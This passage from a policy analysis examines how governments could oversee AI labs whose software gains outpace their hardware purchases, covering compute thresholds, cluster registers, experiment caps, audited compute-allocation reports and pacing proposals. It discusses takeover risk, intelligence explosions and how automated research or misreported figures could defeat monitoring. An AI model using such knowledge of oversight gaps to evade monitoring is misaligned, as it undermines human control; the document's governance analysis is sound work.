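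The main drawback is that the rule would cover more and more developers. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, which a start-up or a university group could afford. Even the present threshold will cover many more models than its designers had in mind. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that the number of notable models past 10^26 FLOP will reach about 30 by 2027 and exceed 200 by 2030. The investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

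Some proposals would instead raise the threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a threshold that rises so that it applies only to a small number of frontier systems. This suits a rule meant to cover whichever developers are in the lead, but a falling threshold is better suited to a rule about a fixed level of danger. A rising threshold would also make the fixed-hardware gap worse. If it rose 4.5-fold a year, in line with past growth in training compute, it would pass 2 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. The example lab would then have to use its whole cluster for about 19 months to reach it, so none of its new models would be likely to qualify, however good they were.

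Maldonado would drop the fixed number and have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses such a definition, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This is the right target in principle because it applies however a lab achieved the capability, but someone has to test models that only the developer can use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if dangerous properties trigger the rule, developers have a reason not to look for them.

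### Registering clusters that companies already have

A register would cover the hardware a company already has as well as the hardware it buys. The 2023 executive order came close by requiring companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. If that requirement were revived and specified the arithmetic precision that the order left out, the example lab would be on the register from the first day.

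A lab's register entry would not change as its models improved, so it would show regulators which companies have enough chips for rapid software-driven progress, but not when that progress begins. A licence to operate a large cluster could do more because it can carry conditions. For example, it might require the lab to notify the regulator before moving a large share of its chips from serving customers to research, which the lab could do without buying more hardware.

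Belfield suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. This gives a company that wants to expand a good reason to join, but it gives little reason to a lab content with the cluster it already has.

A register would have to list users as well as owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A leading lab can therefore add a lot of compute by renting chips that are already running, without anyone making or exporting new ones. A list of owners would not have shown Anthropic's agreement to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX's AI business, which gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, three times the example cluster.

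Outsiders can already find many of the sites. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Finding out who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and services such as recommendations.

Cloud companies hold much of the missing information. They record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing and other business reasons, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. The records don't cover chips that a company runs for itself, and nobody combines them across providers.

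A domestic register of very large clusters would have modest costs, but they would rise quickly if the register also had to include small clusters. A 90-day run that takes 32,000 H100s today could take 3,200 after a single tenfold gain, as the table shows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a monitoring scheme must either expand over time or start large. A government would then have to find owners with a reason to hide, which a filing requirement can't do by itself.

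### Rules triggered by the size of the company

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of a characteristic of the company, such as heavy spending on AI research, rather than because of any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for such rules in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

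The example lab would probably qualify. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour costs about $1.75 billion a year. If 60 percent of that goes to research, the lab spends $1.05 billion on research before salaries. The largest labs are far above the threshold. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly ten times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

Part of the argument for this trigger is that training compute is becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether synthetic data, restarted runs and failed techniques should count, and what happens if models keep learning after release. They also describe a case very close to the software loop, in which a lab uses a regulated model to automate the search for a better architecture, then trains a new model with that architecture while staying below the threshold. A statute could cover the new model because of its origin,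 but it would have to specify how much of the discovery was due to the regulated model and how much to people, and what happens when the new model discovers another architecture. A spending trigger avoids these questions because it covers the lab throughout.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithmic secret, or combine several models that would be less dangerous on their own. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine changes much less after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can approve products one at a time.

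The trigger only determines who has duties, so its value depends on what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers regularly disclose any major new capabilities in the models they are training, storing or deploying. Developers might also have to report big decisions between these reports, such as adopting a new training method that is likely to bring a substantial gain. If reports were due every three months, the example lab would file two during its half-year without purchases, and both would have to cover unreleased models. That would improve on current law, which required no new notice for 26 rounds of in-house retraining.

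Such a duty would still rely on the lab to recognise a major gain. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a lab could easily decide that its gain was not major.

A trigger based only on spending can also miss a lab that has stopped buying chips. A company that rents chips pays for them every year, but a company that owns them may have paid in full in the year of purchase. Its spending could fall below $1 billion the following year with the same cluster running at full capacity. The statute could prevent this by counting what the chips would cost to rent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends independent thresholds for cost and compute, which would also work, since a compute threshold applies regardless of who owns the chips. It also advises counting all of a project's compute, because rules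 that count only the final training run, or leave out discarded branches, let developers omit much of their work.

Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tests for common control in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier companies. Their argument seems right for the leading American labs.

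*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite worry, that company-wide thresholds could cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting AI research spending instead of revenue removes most of this problem, but someone then has to separate that spending from the rest of the business, which can be difficult, as in Google's case.

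The more serious objection is that small companies could also acquire dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. Rapid software progress makes the problem worse because efficient methods spread. An entity-based rule would cover the lab that made a breakthrough, but not necessarily a company that repeated it two years later at a hundredth of the cost.

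Laws can also mix the approaches. California's SB 53 combines a training threshold with a revenue test, so it covers the leading labs as companies. For those labs, a new trigger would add less than the regular disclosures that could come with it. In Congress, the similar FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set requirements in tiers by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

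### Capping compute for experiments

A government could go further and cap how much compute a lab may use for experiments. If experiments really are the bottleneck on a fixed cluster, the cap would slow the research itself.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how tight the cap would have to be. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the computation in its experiments and work out the speed of the hardware. Some papers did not give enough information to work out both figures.

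The table gives four of his examples. The last two columns convert the figures to the example cluster and to the peak speed of an H100.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on 100,000 H100s | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 1 second | 0.09 |
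| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 16 seconds | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Helps train large models across many chips | Negligible | Negligible | 51 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation. Many of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, though they sometimes needed many chips at once.

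Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. Limiting total computation to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting the hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless very tight. He gives the example of a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, an amount of computation the example cluster performs in 25 seconds.

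Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute to develop than the study's estimates, perhaps much more. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that need less of it. Barnett covers only pre-training, and only innovations that reached open models, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning or for the private methods of the largest labs.

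Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight, but the Transformer, which fits easily under both caps, mattered far more than most. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a lab under a tight cap might have invented it without finding out how good it was.

Caps may become more effective because experiments are getting bigger. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The example cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so such a cap would still stop a lab from using most of its chips for experiments.

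Enforcement would be hard on chips that are already running. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100s already have performance counters that a regulator could use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chips' owner. The lab would also have to separate the compute it uses for experiments from the compute it uses for training, serving customers and running its own research agents, and no law yet requires this accounting.

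A cap would also slow useful research, including research on safety. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes for activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. A lab would then have a strong incentive to describe its other experiments as safety work, and it can be hard to tell safety research from other research.

### Monitored sites and limits on research

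The most far-reaching option is to control the chips, the training runs and some of the research together. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a regime, which governments could use if they came to see further AI development as an unacceptable risk. It would ban training above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing and track new ones from the factory. Governments would also restrict research that made general-purpose AI more capable or training easier to hide, and would verify each other's compliance.

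*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so for now the limits are consistent with each other.

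This regime would cover the example lab. Inspectors would monitor its cluster, and each weekly retraining round of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the ban. Existing chips matter as much as new ones under this regime. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a large hidden cluster would remain a threat even after new production made it a tiny share of the world total.

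The limits on research exist because of software progress. If efficiency triples every year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year, so the limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. Barnett expects that chip-based controls would eventually become infeasible if this continued. Scher and colleagues would enforce the research limits through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections, and would allow monitored training runs to use only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

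The treaty would severely restrict useful work. People could go on using today's models, and it would exempt specialised AI such as self-driving cars. But its training limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, took about four times as much, so developers could not legally train even a model of that size again. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would also end the benefits of existing models.

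Automated research could also defeat the regime. Interviews and whistleblowing rely on people who know about the research, and Barnett says restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the research. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use as well as training. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no method exists to prove that every copy is gone.

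METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that leading models already contribute substantially to AI research, so the milder version of the regime, which allows free use of existing models, may not remain workable for long. Barnett stresses that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and so favors preparing early by tracking chips and developing monitoring methods. A government might reasonably do both without wanting a ban. The full regime makes sense only for governments that have already decided to stop frontier development, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist.

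### What chip controls still achieve

Rules about chip sales don't affect a lab that buys no new chips, but so far every leading lab is still buying them. The world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI figures that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Growth seems to have slowed since then, with Epoch AI putting it at 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At either rate, chips less than a year old make up 60 to 70 percent of the total. A condition attached to every new chip would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute within about a year, although the older chips would still be enough for many clusters the size of the example lab's.

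More chips also speed up the software loop, because they let a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers. If research responds twice as strongly to compute as to labour, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, tripling a lab's compute would roughly double its research effort with no additional researchers. A lab that stopped buying chips would give up that advantage while its competitors kept it, which is probably the main reason none has stopped.

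Chip controls also affect how many rivals can follow a leader. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. These are single sites, not national totals, but they show how large the gap can be. A developer with a fourteenth of the compute would need algorithms 14 times as efficient to train an equally good model in the same time. Achieving that would take about two and a half years if efficiency tripled each year, 14 months if it rose tenfold each year, and eight months at the 60-fold annual rate that MIRI estimated for catching up.

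The delay affects large-scale training and use more than the discovery of new methods. Barnett thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. A rival might discover the same methods but be able to run far fewer AI researchers with them.

Hardware limits can matter even after regulators have missed the start of a software-driven rise, because gains from chips and software multiply. Suppose the example lab makes its algorithms 32 times as efficient before any regulator notices. Its 100,000 chips can then train models that would once have required 3.2 million. If it also triples its cluster, the figure rises to 9.6 million. A government that finds out late can't reverse the 32-fold gain, but it could still prevent the tripling. For a lab in the United States, this would take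 a new legal power, since export controls don't cover domestic purchases.

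## Reporting how compute is used

A lab can change how it uses its chips without buying new ones. Over a weekend, it could move 30,000 of them from serving customers to running experiments. Regular reports on how the lab divides its compute would reveal this change, while export licences, training thresholds and registers of clusters would not.

Such reports would also cover work that training thresholds mostly miss. Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, is that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If the example lab gave 60,000 of its 100,000 H100s to research and divided them the same way, about 54,000 would be doing something other than final training on an average day.

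### From a job log to a published report

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a detailed scheme for such reports, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It works as follows:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. It converts the chip time into GPU-hours on a common chip, such as an H100.
3. It separates the jobs that improve AI capabilities from all the others.
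4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
5. An outside auditor checks them.

The log records who ran each job, on which type of chip, when, and for how many GPU-hours. For a job that runs a trained model, it also includes the model, the amount of text and a transcript, unless the company has promised not to keep the user's data. For a research job, it includes the code, the datasets, and links to the AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs or agents the job started. A lab could use those links to count the experiments its agents launched, which could help measure AI R&D automation.

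The ratio used to convert different chips to a common unit can change the reported share of compute by several percentage points. Imagine a cluster of 90,000 H100s and 10,000 newer chips. Each newer chip trains models twice as fast as an H100 and runs them for customers three times as fast. Suppose 60,000 of the H100s do capability research. That research uses 55 percent of the cluster's compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, but 50 percent if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

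Sorting the jobs into categories is harder. Dean and Larsen treat any computation that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training better models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. AI agents doing research for the lab therefore count, although current law doesn't count their work toward training totals. Idle chips are a separate category that covers spares, downtime and racks the company hasn't started using.

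Each published report would give the overall split, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If the company had misfiled 10 percent of that compute, the sample would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misfiled project. If it had misfiled only 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent in one report but 98 percent over the 13 reports in half a year. Readers would still have to recognise from a short description that a project was misfiled.

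Companies also need to face a penalty for reporting false figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires of large developers. Later, the reports would become part of financial disclosures or fall under a regulation strong enough to deter violations. Executives and directors would then have good reason to check the figures personally.

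The case for an outside auditor is fairly strong. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 AI developers and found that only 21 percent were directly verifiable from the information released with them.

### Two weeks on 100,000 chips

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an invented company that at first uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities. Under pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research), that share falls to 20 percent, and the share serving customers rises to 51 percent.

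The table applies their figures to the example cluster. In two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million GPU-hours.

| Use | Share without pacing | Million GPU-hours | Share with pacing | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 21.5 | 19% | 6.4 |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 2% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 6.4 | 51% | 17.1 |
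| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 | 7% | 2.4 |

The overall figures of 66 and 20 percent appear to combine the first two rows. The 1 percent for customer traffic under pacing is the difference between 20 and 19.

The number of chips improving the lab's AI would fall from about 66,000 to 20,000. Weekly retraining takes 8 percent of the cluster, so the lab could continue it and still have 12 percent for experiments and research agents. Training a new model of 10^26 FLOP would take 145 days even if it used the full 20 percent, compared with 29 days on the whole cluster.

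How much this would slow research depends on whether people or AI agents do the work. In the standard formula used earlier, with labour and compute weighted equally and an elasticity of 1, cutting compute to 30 percent of its previous level would reduce research to 55 percent of its previous speed if the staff stayed the same. If AI agents did nearly all the research, the cut would also shrink the workforce, because the agents run on the same chips, and research speed would fall to about 30 percent. A cap on research compute should therefore slow research more as automation advances.

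In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to set up a more durable policy. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

A cap set as a percentage also becomes looser as a cluster grows. If the lab tripled its compute in a year, 20 percent of the new total would equal 60,000 of the original chips, nearly as many as before the cap. This doesn't affect a lab that buys no new hardware, but a rule for growing labs would need to limit GPU-hours as well as the share, or at least require labs to report both.

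### Safety work, customer data and rented chips

Some research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes models both safer and more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all such work is capability research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this kind of over-counting. A definition has to work even when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't use its remaining compute for safety research or for customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities but count any doubtful ones. They suggest dropping their exclusions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if even those prove too hard to judge.

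Over-counting might lead a lab under a tight cap to drop safety work that also improves capabilities. A separate allowance for mixed research would help, but, like an exemption for safety research, it would give companies a reason to relabel their work.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is harder to accept, because Barnett found that some important innovations took very little compute. A compute report might not show when a lab has its best idea, but it would be more likely to show the larger tests and training runs that follow.

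A lab might serve a customer conversation in January, report the compute as customer use, and decide in June to train on the conversation. The January report would have understated capability compute. The lab could correct that report, which is more accurate, or add the GPU-hours to June's total, which is simpler and shows the change when it affects the model.

It is sensible to count rented chips toward the company that uses them, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts them this way because some leading developers rent most of their chips. The cloud company's billing records would also give an auditor an independent total to compare with the lab's log. If a lab rents out some of its own chips, the customer should report the hours it uses them.

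Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab might also use another company's publicly available model for its research. The other company would then report the chips involved as serving customers. An auditor who looked at only one company could miss this, which is a good reason to use the same categories across the industry.

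Trade secrets are easier to protect in a compute report than in a full assessment of a lab's research. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A compute auditor could have the same rights. The auditor would see the full log, but only six percentages would be made public. Because the capability category combines experiments with final training, competitors couldn't tell from the split alone that a large training run had begun.

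### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A limit on research would put companies under pressure to make their numbers look better. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at around 6 percent even under significant pressure of this kind. This is the designers' own estimate, so a trial at a real lab would be valuable.

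An error of 6 percent of all compute would amount to 2 million GPU-hours every two weeks, or 6,000 chips running full time. If a lab reported using 20 percent of its compute for capability research, the true share could be 26 percent. That is still far below 66 percent, so the report could confirm a large cut. But it couldn't rule out one substantial training run, because 6,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for six months could perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

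Two of the main weaknesses are compute missing from the company's records and capability research that the company puts in another category. Dean and Larsen note that both can happen without explicit deception, since people with a target to meet tend to interpret unclear cases in their own favour. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either. They also accept that executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Technology for verifying workloads could reduce the need to trust a company's own log.

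### Other proposals for disclosure

Compute shares measure what goes into research. Several other proposals would have labs disclose how much of the research AI does, or how much it achieves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic published a snapshot of its figures for all three and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

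*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that AI companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in AI R&D automation. It also recommends that Congress legislate for transparency about how companies manage those risks, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protections and published specifications of how models should behave.

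Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Institute for Progress's approach differs mainly in that companies would start by sharing information about automation voluntarily, with legislation used for risk management and incidents.

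Economists want data that would help them test whether AI progress is feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues identify three especially important gaps:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs
- how labs divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and running models for research
- how much AI models contribute to research, such as the share of technical advances they produce

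One example of the efficiency measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. A lab could publish the same measure for a more recent model.

The breakdown of research compute would show changes that don't appear in Dean and Larsen's categories. A lab might use 66 percent of its compute for capability research in both January and June, but between those months move a third of that compute from experiments to AI research agents. The published figure would still be 66 percent, even though AI had taken over much more of the work.

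| Proposal | What labs would disclose | How | What it could show on a fixed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen | Compute by type of use | Reports every two weeks with an outside auditor | Chips moving into or out of research |
| Anthropic | AI's share of research, oversight of agents, compute allocation | Company publishes, outside evaluators verify | Growing automation and chips moving between uses |
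| Fist and colleagues | Trends and risks in AI R&D automation | Public sharing by companies, plus legislation on risks and incidents | Growing automation |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | How companies use AI to develop models | Legal requirement | Growing automation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithmic efficiency, research spending by input, AI's contribution | Companies share data publicly | Software gains and their likely causes |

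Only the economists' list directly includes how much algorithms have improved. That figure is also probably the most sensitive information in the table, since a competitor could use it to judge how far ahead a lab is. A lab could give the full series to an auditor or regulator and publish it later.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fist and colleagues' summary, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace development is a good response.

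Fist and colleagues' evidence on automation includes a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Their claims about risk and pacing rely more on qualitative arguments. They argue that fast progress could give society less time to prepare for AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, let models' abilities outpace companies' monitoring, or concentrate power in a company whose internal models were far better than anyone else's.

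The letter doesn't specify a policy. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that supporters and opponents will keep talking past each other until someone works out what pacing means in practice. He contrasts pacing with a pause, because under pacing governments or companies would choose a speed that security measures and institutions could handle, and could later choose a faster one.

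Fist and colleagues turn the idea into an if-then rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making automated research safer or making society more resilient.

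Under this version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues use the jump in cyber capabilities that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a reference point. Preventing daily jumps of that size would still leave plenty of room for rapid progress.

Lifland would start sooner. He defines pacing as delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability, and gives a constant 10 percent cap on research compute as an example of pacing with no danger threshold. An unconditional cap is easier to enforce because an auditor only has to verify how the lab uses its chips. Under a conditional rule, the auditor would also have to determine when the lab has crossed the threshold, which could be difficult given how widely METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied.

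He also argues that limits should cover research as well as training runs. If a government delays a lab's next run but research continues, unused improvements build up in what he calls a software overhang. If algorithmic efficiency tripled during a one-year delay, the same training run would be equivalent to one with three times as much computation before the delay. That would add about seven points on Epoch AI's capability index all at once. Competitors might also steal or rediscover the improvements during the delay.

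### Where the compute would go

Lawmakers could move a lab's compute away from research in several ways. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute, combined with other limits, as less harmful than token taxes, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training.

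Another option is to limit which models a company may use for research. Under a six-month lag, for example, a lab's research agents could only use models at least six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits. For the example lab, a six-month lag starting on the first day would keep all 26 weekly upgrades out of its research agents until after the half-year ended.

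Whoever sets a cap must also decide who gives up compute for safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute comes from capability research, and customers also get more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers.

Taking compute from customers doesn't affect when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, taking the compute from customers does less harm overall if finishing the technology would greatly increase the value of the services they receive. If the increase is smaller, some of the compute should also come from capability research.

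In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results come within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, not evidence about how dangerous AI is. But the model suggests that the need for more safety research doesn't by itself justify a large cut in capability research, and that the main reason for such a cut would have to be the slowdown itself.

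By December 2026, the debate had moved on to draft principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The case against

Keeping a log should be fairly cheap for a company that already tracks its chips, although classification and auditing would add to the cost. Moving compute to other uses is much more expensive. In the example, 46 percent of the cluster moves away from improving capabilities. Those chips provide about 15.5 million GPU-hours every two weeks. At $2 an hour, renting that much compute would cost $31 million, or about $800 million over a year. The lab would lose less than that, because it could use most of the chips to serve customers. But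 those customers would get more capacity on older models, and the benefits of better models, such as economic growth and new medicines, would arrive later.

Thompson notes in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that even if the labs' calls for pacing are sincere, slower progress at the frontier would also help them strategically, by giving them time to catch up with the effects of their own models' progress. A rule for the whole industry could protect the current leaders from competitors. These are good reasons for someone other than the labs to set the limits, and for auditors to be independent of the labs.

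Companies and governments also worry that rivals would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without China catching up, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American labs reduced capability research from 66 to 20 percent of their compute while Chinese labs stayed at 66 percent, the United States would still have 2.7 times as much compute for that research as China.

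Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies divided the country's compute equally, each would have about 55 percent as much research compute as a pooled Chinese effort after the cut. America's advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work. Leaked algorithms would weaken it further, though Parrack's argument relies more on America's compute than on a few months' lead in research.

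The biggest problem for fixed-hardware rules is that a compute share measures effort rather than results. Suppose the example lab reports every two weeks for half a year that 66 percent of its compute goes to capability research. By the end, it will be 1.7 times as efficient if its algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and 3.2 times as efficient if it grows tenfold. All 13 reports would be the same in both cases.

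The type of research also matters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different training techniques produce different amounts of capability from the same compute. The most relevant example is training for longer reasoning. A lab could therefore improve faster by changing techniques, even if its total research compute stayed the same.

Broad totals are also weak evidence that a company is obeying detailed rules. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers the hardest case, in which governments try to deceive each other, and argues that figures such as the ratio of training to inference reveal little about secret AI development. It calls for evidence about individual workloads. Dean and Larsen's log would contain much of that evidence, so how much of the log the auditor can examine matters more than the published percentages.

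A regulator could learn more by combining the compute reports with a test of results. The quarterly fixed-size training run described earlier would use about 0.3 percent of the example lab's GPU-hours. If the scores rose quickly while the compute split stayed the same, the regulator would have evidence of a software gain that the compute reports alone would not show.

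## Requiring companies to account for AI they use in-house

Compute reports would show how many chips a lab's research agents use, but not how capable the agents are or what they may do without a person's approval. Rules on internal use cover both. They apply when a company uses a model for its own work, whether or not it sells access to the model.

### Why release is too late

Product law usually applies once a company sells a product, because that is when the product can begin to help or harm people. A research agent has much of its effect before it is sold. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe internal use as upstream of release, because the models a company uses today affect what it can sell later and how soon.

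Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In six weeks, the example lab's 100,000 chips can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the lab used to train its main model. If a research agent spent that time building its successor, a rule that applied only from a model's release might cover one the lab had already replaced.

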